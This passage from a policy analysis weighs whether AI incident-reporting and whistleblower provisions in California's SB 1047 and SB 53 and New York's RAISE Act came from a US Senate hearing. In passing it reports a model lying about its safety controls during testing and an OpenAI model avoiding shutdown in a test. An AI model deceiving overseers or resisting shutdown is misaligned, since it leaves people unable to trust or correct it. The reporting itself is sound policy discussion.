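Blumenthal raised incident reporting before any of these state bills existed, so the state provisions could have come from his remarks. But the exchange was too brief to provide much wording for comparison. The announcement of SB 294, seven weeks after the hearing, doesn't mention a duty to report incidents. If Wiener had been working from the hearing, that duty would have been an obvious one to include, since all three witnesses had agreed with it.

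The overlap in supporters adds little evidence that the state provision came from the federal proposal. Bengio backed a reporting requirement at the hearing, and a year later he supported SB 1047, which contained one. But the letter he signed for the bill praises its testing and whistleblower provisions and doesn't mention incident reports.

Other laws better explain details such as the reporting deadlines. A 2022 federal statute requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act have the same deadline and a similar starting point. SB 53's 15-day deadline matches what Anthropic requested in July 2024 and the EU AI Act's general deadline for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. These matches suggest borrowing, but both deadlines are common enough that a drafter could have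 chosen them independently.

SB 53's rule on deceptive models has no obvious source. Wiener's office gives the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its safety controls work. The office calls the rule a world first, and if that is right, the rule didn't come from an earlier law. The senators and witnesses had not discussed which events companies should report, so it probably didn't come from them either.

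### Whistleblower protection: weak evidence

SB 1047's whistleblower clause cannot have come from the Senate testimony of Helen Toner, William Saunders and Margaret Mitchell, because California's legislature gave the bill its final approval on 29 August 2024, 19 days before they testified. Bengio, Russell and their co-authors had endorsed the clause on 7 August. The bill could instead have influenced the testimony, since Saunders had publicly supported it in August.

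The testimony and the clause more likely both came from the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements and the employees' "right to warn" letter of 4 June 2024. Saunders signed the letter, and Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed it. California publishes each version of a bill, so a reader can check how far the letter influenced SB 1047 by comparing the clause before and after 4 June. Any protection for reporting dangers that break no law can't have come from the letter if it was already in the earlier text.

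Wiener introduced SB 53 after the Senate hearing, so the hearing could have been the source of its whistleblower protection. But he had already put a broader version of that protection into SB 1047, so he didn't need the hearing for the idea. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act can't be the source because he introduced it in May 2025, after the first version of SB 53.

SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", while Grassley's bill and New York's labour law say "substantial and specific danger". The phrase goes back to a 1978 federal law protecting civil servants, so the shared wording doesn't show that any of these drafters copied another.

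In his talk, less than two weeks before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, Bores called whistleblower protection the most common element of that year's state frontier bills. The New York bill he described still protected people who report catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken, so legislators seem to have removed that clause in the final days. To explain why states should act quickly, he cited California's expert group, Anthropic's call for regulation and a test in which an OpenAI model sometimes avoided being shut down, but he didn't mention the Senate hearings.

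The evidence that the hearing produced the state clauses is therefore weak. The evidence that the scientists had influence outside Congress is somewhat stronger, because Bengio, Hinton and Russell backed both the employees' letter and SB 1047's clause before Newsom made his decision. But they were supporting a request that AI company employees had made first.
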